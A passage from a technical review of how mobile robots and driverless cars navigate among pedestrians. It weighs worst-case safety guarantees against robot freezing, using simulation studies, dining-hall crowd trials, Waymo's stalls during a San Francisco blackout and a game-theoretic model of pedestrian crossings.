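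Suppose nine out of ten recorded errors are 0.2 and the tenth is 1.0. With *λ* = 0.5, only the last error exceeds the buffer, by 0.5, so the average excess is 0.05. To bring the average down to 0.01, the level used in the experiments, *λ* has to rise to 0.9. The full method also gives recent errors more weight and adds a small correction for the limited number of samples. The calculation doesn't require errors to follow a normal distribution or any other particular distribution.

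Under the resulting theorem, a robot that is safe now will be safe at the next step with at least a chosen probability. The theorem requires forecasting errors to have an upper limit and new encounters to resemble the recorded ones. In the experiments, Gonzales and colleagues aimed for 99% safety. Each run of their head-on test had 80 steps of a tenth of a second. If each step had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a run would be 55%.

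Gonzales and colleagues ran the head-on test 100 times. In each run, one simulated person passed the robot on the left or right at random, and the robot had eight seconds to reach its goal. They then ran five crowd scenarios 100 times each, using a model trained on recordings to simulate the pedestrians. They compared a buffer that adapts to the situation with a fixed buffer and with a barrier function that does not account for uncertainty.

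| Test and method | Collisions | Safety violations | Goal reached in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, no buffer | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| Head-on, fixed buffer | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| Head-on, adaptive buffer | 2% | 15% | 78% |
| Crowd, no buffer | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd, fixed buffer | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd, adaptive buffer | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The fixed buffer shows the freezing robot problem in a system with a probabilistic guarantee. With a single person ahead and no hostile behaviour in the model, the robot avoided every collision but reached its goal in only 14 of 100 runs. The adaptive buffer restored most of the lost progress but led to two collisions. In the crowd, the more cautious fixed buffer led to more collisions than the adaptive one. The study reports no travel times, and the deadline is its only measure of lost time.

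The adaptive robot fell well short of 99%. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't fully guarantee safety in practice, because the neural network that estimates the buffer during the encounter makes errors. They also expect the method to do worse if people behave differently from the people in its data. The calibration runs used simulated people too, so the buffer allows for errors in forecasting simulated people and may be too small for a real corridor.

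### What the worst case costs indoors

Hu, Siu and Chen (2026) kept the worst-case game in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* and tested it with real people. Their robot searches for a route step by step and discards any step that is unsafe according to a precomputed game against a person. The modelled person walks at 0.8 metres per second but can turn in any direction at any moment. The robot does not try to infer people's intentions.

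One version of the planner discards steps that lead into the unsafe set. A stricter version also discards steps where the safety margin shrinks too quickly, and it becomes even stricter when the robot is near a person or facing them. A third planner, included for comparison, treats each person as a fixed obstacle at their current position.

In a simulated head-on encounter with a person who never reacted, the stricter version succeeded in all five runs, and the other two planners failed in all five. The less strict version began to turn only when it was close to the unsafe set, and by then the robot couldn't turn sharply enough. Both versions used the same game, so this failure is a warning about guarantees of this kind. In a second simulation, where the robot had to cross a continuous stream of people, both versions succeeded every time. The stricter one took 39.9 seconds on average and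 the less strict one took 31.2.

In the real trial, the robot patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room three times. The people walked between fixed points and did not give way to the robot while it was moving.

| Planner | Time with one person | Time with two people | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter version | 157.6 s | 264.3 s | 0 |
| Less strict version | 118.2 s | 171.3 s | 0 |
| People as fixed obstacles | 111.5 s | 134.9 s | 1 with one person, 3 with two |

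With one person in the room, the less strict version took 6% longer than the planner that collided, and with two people it took 27% longer. The stricter version took 41% and 96% longer, and stopped often. The worst-case guarantee against a walking person thus slowed the robot much more when a second person came in. Hu and colleagues accept that the worst-case assumption can make the robot overly conservative.

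The trial made the robot's task easier by having people avoid it when it was standing still. Stopping was therefore always safe, which it would not be against an unrestricted adversary. The planner also checks people one at a time, which would not have been enough for the car between two hostile drivers. The assumed walking speed of 0.8 metres per second is well below an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4.

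### Keeping one way out

*HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that flies a small drone near people without narrowing its human model in response to a forecast. The forecast of a person's movement affects only the drone's intended route, while the safety constraint uses the person's current pose and fixed limits on how fast each part of the body can move and accelerate. A wrong forecast can therefore lead to a poor route, but it doesn't loosen the constraint, so the limits never have to widen after someone moves unexpectedly.

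Schaefer and colleagues make the system less conservative by letting the drone's planned path cross a person's forward reachable set, as long as the drone could still be somewhere outside that set at each future moment.

Suppose that in one second a person could be anywhere within 1.5 metres of where they are now, and the drone could be anywhere from 1 to 3 metres to one side of that spot. The two ranges overlap between 1 and 1.5 metres, but the system lets the drone continue because it could still get out of the person's reach. The system would reject a command that shifted the drone's range to run from 1.4 metres on that side of the spot to 0.6 metres on the other, because the person could then reach every part of it.

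The constraint applies only to the next command, and the drone repeats the calculation after each step. Schaefer and colleagues prove that this keeps the drone safe indefinitely if people stay within the assumed limits on speed and acceleration, the drone has exact information about its own state and theirs and flies as modelled, and the calculation always has a solution. If there is no solution, for example after a sensor failure, the drone relaxes the constraint and moves away from the person.

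They tested the system on a real drone and in simulations with recorded human movement. They report that it avoided collisions without excessive caution, despite imperfect forecasts, and that the barrier-based and prediction-based alternatives did not manage this. As with the replayed traffic, the simulated people followed their recorded movements whatever the drone did.

It is hardest to guarantee that a solution always exists in a crowd. The look-ahead check compares the drone with one person, or one part of a body, at a time. Schaefer and colleagues note that several of these together can reach everywhere the drone can go, even when none of them could alone. This would happen to a ground robot between the four people on the grid if it were as fast as they are. It would pass every look-ahead check until it had no safe next position left. A drone could escape upwards if the ceiling were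 high enough.

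## Trials of robots in real crowds

Recorded pedestrians can't step aside for a robot, and simulated ones do so only as programmed. To see what a real crowd would do, Trautman and colleagues sent a robot through the Caltech dining hall at lunchtime for about three months. They completed 488 of roughly 800 attempted runs and published the results in 2013, with a journal version in 2015.

### Five ways across a dining hall

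The robot had to travel six metres between the food counters. A typical lunch had between five and thirty diners there, and nobody told them how to behave. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planner received tracking data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot, which is roughly what the robot's own sensors could supply.

Trautman and colleagues compared five ways of steering. The noncooperative planner forecast each diner's path separately, using recordings of where diners tend to linger, then searched for a quick route with a low risk of collision. The basic cooperative planner used the joint forecast described earlier, in which the robot and the diners make room for one another, but assumed each diner was heading for a single known place. A fuller version allowed for several possible goals, such as the different food counters. A reactive planner drove straight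 towards the robot's destination and adjusted only its speed. The fifth method, used as a benchmark, was remote control by six people.

An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, the operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

| Way of steering | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
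| Noncooperative planner | 126 | 80 (63%) |
| Basic cooperative planner | 89 | 25 (28%) |
| Cooperative planner with multiple goals | 108 | 21 (19%) |
| Remote control | 85 | none, by definition |

That leaves 80 runs for the reactive planner, which was also safe by design.

The basic cooperative planner did much better than the noncooperative one, even though it used a cruder forecast of where each diner was going. This supports Trautman's view that modelling cooperation matters more than predicting individuals well. Adding multiple goals to the cooperative planner made it safer but no faster.

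### Why the timid planner was unsafe

The noncooperative planner's forecasts didn't allow for diners stepping aside, so it had trouble finding a safe path through the middle of the room. The robot often tried to creep along the walls instead, but its steering wasn't precise enough for that. A robot that plans to pass 10 centimetres from a wall will hit it if it drifts 15 centimetres towards it. If a robot 50 centimetres wide drifted that far from the middle of a one-metre gap between two diners, it would still have 10 centimetres to spare, and the diners could also move.

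Trautman and colleagues count the robot's hugging of the wall as a form of freezing. The cooperative planners more often steered the robot into the crowd, and people then made way.

More than half of the noncooperative planner's runs were unsafe at densities of 0.3 people per square metre and above, and more than 80% were unsafe at 0.55 and above. For the cooperative planner with multiple goals, fewer than 30% of runs were unsafe at densities up to 0.65.

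The overall percentages exaggerate the difference, however, because the noncooperative planner faced denser crowds. When runs are grouped into bands by average density, 58 of the noncooperative planner's 126 runs fall into the four densest bands, compared with 21 of 108 for the cooperative planner with multiple goals. If that cooperative planner had faced the same mix of densities, with its observed rate of unsafe runs in each band, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe. The same adjustment gives about 42% for the basic version.

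On these figures, the noncooperative planner was unsafe about twice as often as the version with multiple goals, compared with more than three times as often in the raw percentages. The cooperative planners still have a substantial advantage after this adjustment, though it is rough because the version with multiple goals made only five runs in the two densest bands.

No planner was reliably safe in a packed room. In the two densest bands, where diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, 15 of 16 noncooperative runs were unsafe, as were 11 of 14 with the basic cooperative planner and all five with multiple goals. Trautman and colleagues nevertheless describe the planner with multiple goals in their abstract as comparable to human operators at densities near one person per square metre, which can be true only of its travel time. The human operators also found the robot extremely hard to steer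 above 0.8 people per square metre, but they outperformed the planners at every density, so the planners were missing routes that existed.

### The planner that waited

The figure of 0.55 people per square metre in the earlier calculations comes from the reactive planner. Ten times a second, the planner forecast the diners' movements half a second ahead, which is how long the robot needed to stop from its top speed of 0.3 metres per second. It then compared several speeds, discarded those with too high a probability of collision, and chose the fastest of the rest. Trautman and colleagues had set the limit on that probability as high as they safely could.

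At top speed the trip would have taken 20 seconds. With the reactive planner, the actual time rose more and more steeply as the crowd grew denser, while for the other planners and the human operators it rose roughly in proportion to density. When the starting density was above 0.55, the reactive robot moved extremely slowly or stood still until enough diners had left for it to finish. Their leaving lowered the average density over the run, so the study contains no reactive runs with an average above 0.55.

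Some of this delay came from the planner's simplicity. It could not steer around anyone, so a single diner in its path could hold it up. It also stopped completely when a collision was imminent, and Trautman and colleagues point out that diners can't easily tell whether a motionless robot is waiting for them or switched off.

The cooperative robot, by contrast, turned on the spot while its planner searched for a way out. One diner who had come to inspect it kept stepping sideways to stay in front of it, which the researchers called the "robot dance". If turning helped diners see that the robot was trying to get past, the reactive planner's slow progress may be partly due to its stillness as well as its caution.

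### A robot in a sun hat

The researchers had to make the robot noticeable. Their first version, with a laptop on top and a camera about 90 centimetres up, was nearly invisible to diners once the crowd density passed 0.3 people per square metre. They rebuilt it with roughly the bulk of a human torso, gave it a tablet for a face and put a sun hat on its head. Signs at the doors warned diners about the robot and the filming.

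All of this probably made people more willing to give way. The operator walking nearby may have had the same effect, and Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the operator likely influenced the crowd. The influence may also have differed between planners, because a conspicuous robot benefits more from people's attention when it drives towards them than when it creeps along a wall. With a plain delivery robot and no escort, the difference between the planners might therefore be smaller, and all of them might have more unsafe runs.

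The operator also had to judge whether a collision was being avoided, and the paper doesn't describe any attempt to hide which planner was running. It reports that every effort was made to keep conditions the same, but it doesn't mention randomly assigning planners to lunch hours, which would have helped to even out the crowd densities. It also doesn't explain what happened in the roughly 300 attempts missing from the results.

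An unsafe run is one that the operator cut short. Some of these runs might have ended harmlessly, so the percentages in the table aren't collision rates. They aren't freezing rates either. Trautman and Patel later cited the trials as evidence of "frequent robot halting", but the 2013 paper doesn't count halts. It documents freezing through the reactive planner's travel times and a description of the wall-hugging.

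### What the trials can support about adversarial models

None of the planners tested in the dining hall treated people as adversaries or had a formal proof of safety. Trautman and colleagues considered inevitable collision states, a method that identifies states from which every available control leads to a collision. They left it out because it is limited to deterministic settings, where the planner knows how everyone will move.

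The trials show that forecasts that ignore people's reactions can make a robot less safe and less able to cross a room, even when the planner weights people's possible movements by probability. They don't measure how much performance the robot would have lost under a worst-case guarantee in the same room.

The reactive planner gives indirect evidence of how a verified controller would have performed, because it also refused risky speeds and stopped when no acceptable speed was left. A controller that guarded against every possible movement over the same half-second would have had to refuse those speeds too, and probably others. If it had followed the same straight line, it would have stalled at the same crowd densities or lower ones. This conclusion follows from the stricter requirement and was not observed in the trials. A verified controller that could steer might have done better.

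A bounded human model might not have helped the dining-hall robot much, even under passive safety, which requires only that the robot be at rest when anyone touches it. If the robot stops from 0.3 metres per second in half a second, accelerates at the same rate and replans ten times a second, it needs about 1.1 metres of clearance from people who might walk at 1.4 metres per second. In the crowd on the grid, it would have had only 17.5 centimetres on each side.

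Direct evidence from real people comes from the much smaller patrol trial by Hu and colleagues. With two people present, the stricter worst-case planner took almost twice as long as the planner that treated them as fixed obstacles. This shows more clearly than anything from the dining hall how much worst-case planning can slow a robot, but it provides little evidence about lunchtime crowds.

### Freezing in later simulations

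Most of the later comparisons that measure freezing used simulated people. Several included the dynamic window approach, the widely used method behind the reactive planner. In its usual form, this method can steer the robot as well as change its speed. It predicts where each possible next movement would lead, then picks the best one that avoids obstacles.

Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, tried to prevent freezing without relying on people to cooperate. Their method finds the pedestrians likely to block the robot, predicts their positions a moment later, and draws the smallest convex shape around them. The robot then turns just far enough to avoid that area, often passing behind the nearest person.

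A simulated robot counted as frozen if it got stuck or moved back and forth for more than ten seconds. In one test, a single pedestrian walked towards the robot at one metre per second and stopped in front of it. When the pedestrian started three metres away, the dynamic window approach and two planners trained by trial and error froze in every attempt. When the pedestrian started four metres away, they froze in 81% to 100% of attempts. The robot using Frozone never froze at either distance.

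There was only one pedestrian, so crowding can't explain why the older planners froze. They froze because they started to avoid the pedestrian too late. Turning away early solved this problem without any model of cooperation, an exception to the claim that a robot needs one to avoid freezing.

Sathyamoorthy and colleagues reported success rates for the crowd tests, but no freezing rates. With 15 pedestrians in a corridor, the robot using Frozone reached its goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 10% to 40% for the other planners. With five pedestrians moving at random, one of the older planners succeeded in 70% of attempts and Frozone in 60%. All the reported rates are multiples of 10%, so there may have been only ten attempts per test. The team also ran the method on two real robots but reported no counts. They observed that people generally helped by avoiding the robots,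 and they concede that they can't eliminate freezing without human cooperation.

Eliminating freezing can also increase collisions. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot in narrow indoor spaces. They compared a standard planner, which used the dynamic window approach for local movements, with one that learned those movements by trial and error. The robot had 125 seconds to reach its goal.

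| Simulated pedestrians | Standard planner, out of time | Standard planner, collided | Learned planner, out of time | Learned planner, collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 2.5% | 0% | 2% |
| 8 | 23% | 3% | 0% | 11.5% |
| 16 | 35% | 2.7% | 0% | 19.5% |

As the space filled up, the standard planner stalled more often and the learned planner hit more people. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues note that a real robot could also have a safety stop triggered by its sensors. Even if that stop had turned every collision into a stall, the learned planner would have failed in 19.5% of runs with 16 pedestrians, about half the standard planner's failure rate. So not all of the standard planner's stalling was necessary for safety. But the simulated pedestrians made room for the robot, and a learned planner may depend on that.

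In the recorded crowds used by Trautman and Patel, the dynamic window approach was both overcautious and unsafe, like the noncooperative planner in the dining hall. Its route was more than 25% longer than the human walker's in 48% of the 181 short runs, and about four times as long in the worst case. In 24% of runs it came closer to someone than any two recorded pedestrians had come to each other. Trautman and Patel's own cooperative planner took a route more than 25% longer than the walker's in 1% of runs, and came that close to someone in 5%. Trautman and Patel suggest that evasive movements in a congested space can themselves cause near-collisions, but they accept that a test on recorded crowds can only rule a planner out, not show that it will work among real people.

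A more recent simulation, *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, used much denser crowds. The robot trained with 11 to 16 pedestrians in an arena three metres square and was then tested with up to 21, or 2.3 people per square metre. It reached its goal in more than 99% of runs but avoided collisions in only 86%. A conventional method calculates collision-free velocities on the assumption that everyone shares the work of avoiding each other. It stayed safe but often froze because the crowd was too dense for any velocity to be collision-free.

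### Recent field trials

A robot with a cooperative planner has since travelled much farther among real people. In *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) drove a robot 6.73 kilometres around a university campus in Munich. The planner predicts how the two people most likely to collide with the robot will react, and chooses the robot's path in the same calculation. It treats everyone else as a fixed obstacle.

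The robot drove itself for one hour and 52 minutes, so it averaged about one metre per second including any pauses, and long stalls can't have taken up much of that time. But people took over the controls 49 times, about once every 137 metres, and a takeover could have cut a stall short. More than half of the takeovers happened on pavements beside roads, where the robot sometimes tried to drive off the edge because it couldn't detect downward steps.

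These preliminary results don't include a count of stalls or a comparison with another planner. Even in the busiest area, the robot had only about three people in view on average, so it rarely encountered a crowd like the one in the dining hall at noon.

Other demonstrations took place in busier surroundings. The robot in *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) drove through an outdoor gym, where people often blocked its way, a subway station and a shopping mall. It covered 109 metres in the mall and avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly from behind a corner. Like the 150-metre corridor run in *Following Is All You Need*, this shows that a current robot can get through crowded places, but not how often it would get stuck if it made the same trip every day.

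Researchers have also begun to measure how people feel when they pass a robot. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), volunteers walked towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide, then rated their comfort and the robot's smoothness of movement, distance and speed. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) describes similar trials with 32 volunteers, including some trials with several pedestrians in the hallway.

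The first of these studies provides limited evidence about freezing because the researchers asked volunteers to react to the robot as if it were a bicycle on a sidewalk, so that both sides would give way. The block-carrying trials by Stratton and colleagues showed that a robot in a real corridor can't count on people to give way.

Commercial robots that work among the public still freeze. For *Walking with Robots*, researchers recorded six hours of video of two models of cleaning robot at a large European airport. One robot was sweeping around an empty gate when a plane arrived and passengers began to stream out. It got stuck behind a luggage trolley in the middle of the flow, and people had to walk around it until a cleaning supervisor drove it away.

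In another clip, a robot headed for a gap in a café queue. The customers moved apart to let it through, but it stopped and stayed where it was, even after one of them widened the gap. It eventually went around the queue. The customers offered the cooperation that Trautman's planners would have relied on, but the robot didn't use it.

The researchers chose clips that illustrate difficulties, so these incidents can't show how often the robots freeze. They note that the robots moved without trouble much of the time and could get around without hitting anyone. Staff take over when the robots get too close to people, and prefer to run them at night, when the gates are quieter.

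## What driverless cars and delivery robots show on public streets

A driverless car may stop because it expects the people around it to behave dangerously, because its sensors or map leave it unsure about the road, or because it is waiting for a remote worker to answer a request for help. Bystanders can't tell these stops apart, and the companies that could rarely publish the details. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had to explain many such stops after a blackout in San Francisco.

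### Halted at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

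Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the reply. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but from about 5 p.m. they sent requests faster than the remote workers could answer.

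A small overload is enough to cause long waits. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car in line will wait seven and a half minutes.

The documented cause is therefore that cars unsure about the signal waited for remote help, but this doesn't account for every stop. Waymo also mentions erratic drivers, heavy traffic and cars yielding behind other stationary vehicles, but doesn't say how many stops each caused. It adds that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received.

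One stranded passenger offered another explanation, telling TTNews (2025) that many people were crossing at the dark junction and that he believed the car "just didn't know what to do". Either a cautious model of pedestrians or a delayed reply from a remote worker could produce such a stop. Nothing in Waymo's two accounts suggests that its cars treat people as unrestricted adversaries.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The agency warns that its staff had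 more urgent things to do than record incidents, and that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

Even a progress requirement wouldn't fully account for this harm, because it covers only the robot's own journey, and the people who most needed to move here were in other vehicles.

Waymo now marks regions where there is a blackout so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests, and it has added an alert for sudden increases in requests. Neither repair involved its model of people. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said that the federal government should also require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

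### Fireworks, floods and a kerb ramp

Around a dozen Waymos got stuck amid crowds after the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, for so long that some ran out of battery power. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) attributes the stall to traffic, large crowds and unexpected road closures. In Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, the company cites the closures. Human drivers were stuck in the same jam, one of them for two hours, so some of the waiting had nothing to do with automation. It is unknown how much of the rest came from caution around pedestrians.

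In other cases, the uncertainty was about the road rather than people. Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November 2026 after its cars blocked flooded intersections, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In May, the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio. A car that can't judge the depth of water may stop when it could safely continue or drive in when it should stop, and a better model of people would not prevent either error.

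Delivery robots are harder to assess because the California filings cover only passenger services. The best-known case is from 2019. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, wrote in CityLab that a delivery robot stood motionless on the kerb ramp she needed as she crossed a road, and that the traffic light changed while she was still in the road. Her account shows that a stationary robot can put someone in danger without touching them. It doesn't explain why the robot had stopped, and a single incident can't show how often delivery robots get stuck.

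### Struck from behind

A cautious car can also cause a rear-end collision by braking hard for something that never happens. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. To avoid a collision, that driver needs a gap of 3.4 metres if the car in front slows at 2 metres per second squared, and 22.5 metres if it brakes at 6. A driver following at 15 metres would therefore hit a car that braked hard for a pedestrian who was never going to step out, but not one that slowed gently.

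The early crash reports seem to fit this pattern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of California's reports on automated test cars from September 2014 to March 2017. In most of the crashes, someone rear-ended the automated car, usually at or near zero speed. The pattern was similar later, when the cars were driverless. In Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, human drivers had rear-ended the Waymo in 17 of the 25 most serious crashes.

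However, a car that causes few crashes will have a high share caused by others. Suppose human-driven cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 25 of them another driver hits them from behind. An automated car that is hit from behind just as often but avoids 80% of the other crashes has 25 + 15 = 40 crashes. Being hit from behind accounts for 63% of its crashes, compared with 25% for the human-driven cars, although it hesitates no more than a human driver does.

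A stationary car isn't necessarily hesitating, either. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 14 actual and two simulated rear-end collisions, and in all but one, another vehicle struck the Waymo. In eight of the actual collisions, the Waymo was going straight and was either stopped for a traffic signal or sign, or slowing gradually for one or for traffic ahead, as a careful human driver would.

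A fair comparison needs crash rates per mile. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). TechSpot gives the resulting rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

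These totals don't show whether Waymos are hit from behind more often per mile than cars driven by humans. The human crash rate is 3.2 times as high, so Waymos are hit from behind more often only if the share of their crashes that happen this way is more than 3.2 times the human share. If the human share were 20%, Waymo's would have to be above 63%. Waymos were hit from behind in 17 of the 25 serious crashes, or 68%, but the sample is small and the share may be different among all reportable crashes.

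One company's results can't be generalized to all driverless cars. In San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human ride-hail drivers, but a significantly higher one for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. To link any of these collisions to a cautious model of people, investigators would need the car's record of why it slowed down.

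### Waymo makes its cars more assertive

Waymo has acknowledged that its cars used to be too passive. SFist (June 2025) quoted David Margines, Waymo's director of product management: "Being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable". He also claimed that the changes had made the cars safer, though SFist had not seen the data.

Bindley (2025) reported the change in more detail in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Chris Ludwick, another Waymo product manager, told her that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said it needed this to expand its service in San Francisco's busy streets, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

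Waymo cars used to wait when they reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car. They are now more likely to go if they arrive first, Bindley said in an interview for WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). They also now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

The four-way stop is the clearest of these cases in which caution towards people slowed a deployed car, but it doesn't show how the car modelled people. A planner might wait because it allows for a wide range of behaviour from the other driver, because it heavily penalises close encounters, or because someone programmed it to give way in a tie. The delivery truck case is different because a traffic rule held the car back.

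Some people found the new style unsettling. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, and that autumn another Waymo killed a well-known neighbourhood cat. Ludwick declined to comment on specific incidents of rule-breaking but said Waymo designs its cars to follow the rules of the road.

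In December Waymo issued a software recall because some of its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). A CNN investigation also found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists (summarised in Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). None of these reports establishes that the more assertive software was to blame. A car could make an illegal U-turn because it missed a sign, and it might pass a school bus because it failed to recognise the situation.

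Crash statistics could eventually show whether the change made the cars more dangerous, but only a large effect would appear quickly. If assertive driving raised the crash rate by half from 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, it would take about 31 million miles before the change and the same after it for the difference between the two rates to reach twice its standard error. For a 10% increase, each period would need about 650 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, in all cities combined.

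### The crossing game

Passivity may cause a further problem if people learn to take advantage of it. Adam Millard-Ball analysed this possibility in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) by treating a crossing as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. Each gains by going first, but both lose badly if neither gives way.

The numbers in the table are illustrative. Each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff first and the car's second. A payoff of −1 represents a short delay.

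| | Car gives way | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −1 | −100, −20 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

The pedestrian does better by crossing if the car is going to give way, and by waiting if it is going to drive on. The car does better by giving way to a pedestrian who crosses and driving on when the pedestrian waits. The game therefore has two stable outcomes. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car gives way, or the pedestrian waits and the car drives on.

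The pedestrian can't be sure that a human driver will stop, because the driver may be distracted or drunk. Let *p* be the probability that the car keeps going regardless of what the pedestrian does. Crossing then has an expected payoff of −100*p*, compared with −1 for waiting, so crossing is worthwhile only if *p* is below 1%. A pedestrian who thinks that 3% of drivers won't stop will therefore wait for a human driver to pass, but will cross in front of a driverless car that they know always stops, because *p* is then zero.

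Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians will be able to behave with impunity around driverless cars. He expects this to favour neighbourhoods designed for walking, but also to slow the cars in city traffic and perhaps discourage people from adopting them.

The delays could grow quickly on a busy street. Suppose people arrive at a crossing at random, nobody ever waits for a car, and the car needs a gap of five seconds to get through. Standard queueing theory gives its average wait as

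(*e*^(*λT*) − *λT* − 1) / *λ*

where *λ* is the number of people arriving per second and *T* is the gap the car needs. If one person arrives every ten seconds on average, the car waits 1.5 seconds. With one every two seconds it waits 17 seconds, and with one every second it waits almost two and a half minutes.

This kind of freezing can happen without a worst-case human model. A car that predicted every pedestrian perfectly could still be stuck, because it would correctly predict that nobody was going to wait. Designers also can't solve the problem by excluding reckless behaviour from the model. Even under RSS, the car must brake for someone who steps out while it has room to stop, so pedestrians who know this can make it stop for them.

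A more assertive car can change the outcome by moving first. If it sets off while the pedestrian is still on the pavement, the pedestrian has to decide whether to step in front of a moving car, and may doubt that it could stop in time. The car can still brake if the pedestrian steps out. Moving first works only if people are unsure what the car will do, or if the car moves early enough that crossing in front of it would be dangerous.

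The evidence that people exploit cautious cars is weak. Bindley writes that the older Waymos were certain to let other drivers go first at a four-way stop. Those drivers benefited from the cars' caution, and some evidently knew it, but this isn't a measured increase in people pushing ahead. The crowds that crossed at dark signals during the blackout are also weak evidence, since they had no working lights to wait for.

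One field experiment found little sign that people exploit driverless cars. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so that the car appeared to drive itself, and studied 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. But Millard-Ball's prediction depends on people learning that driverless cars always give way, and these pedestrians had no long experience of such cars.

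People also don't always take advantage of a hesitant machine. The airport café customers, for example, made room for the cleaning robot. A direct test of the crossing game would count how often pedestrians step out in front of one fleet's cars as they get used to them, and again after the company makes the cars more assertive.

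## Whether a sound guarantee requires the worst case

According to the strong claim, a safety guarantee is sound only if it models people as unrestricted adversaries. If that is right, every method that gets a robot moving by shrinking its human model also costs it the guarantee. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A guarantee covers only the behaviours in the human model.
2. Only the unrestricted set is certain to contain everything people will do.
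3. A guarantee is sound only if its human model is certain to contain everything people will do.
4. Therefore, only a guarantee for the unrestricted set is sound.

### Testing the premises

A guarantee covers only the behaviours in the human model, and even the unrestricted set may not contain everything people will do, because it needs a top speed. The earlier calculations assume a maximum of 6 metres per second, which leaves out fast sprinters and many cyclists. If the limit were 12 metres per second, the robot that must be at rest before anyone touches it would need 13.8 metres of clearance instead of 7.2, and the model would still leave out a motorcyclist who mounts the pavement.

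The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that the robot moves as modelled. The full-size test car's wheels turned more slowly than its model assumed, and a more hostile model of the other driver would not have helped with that.

The argument fails because it changes the meaning of "sound". A verifier is usually called sound if what it proves is true of the model it was given, and a proof that covers people who walk can meet that standard as well as one that covers people who run. The argument relies on a stricter sense, in which the proof must also be true of the world. Even a proof against an unrestricted adversary is unsound in that sense, because a sensor might fail, so assuming such an adversary has no special status under either definition.

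Designers still have a reason to prefer a larger set of possible human behaviours, because it is less likely to leave out what somebody does next. But this is a matter of degree, and they have to weigh it against how much the larger set limits the robot.

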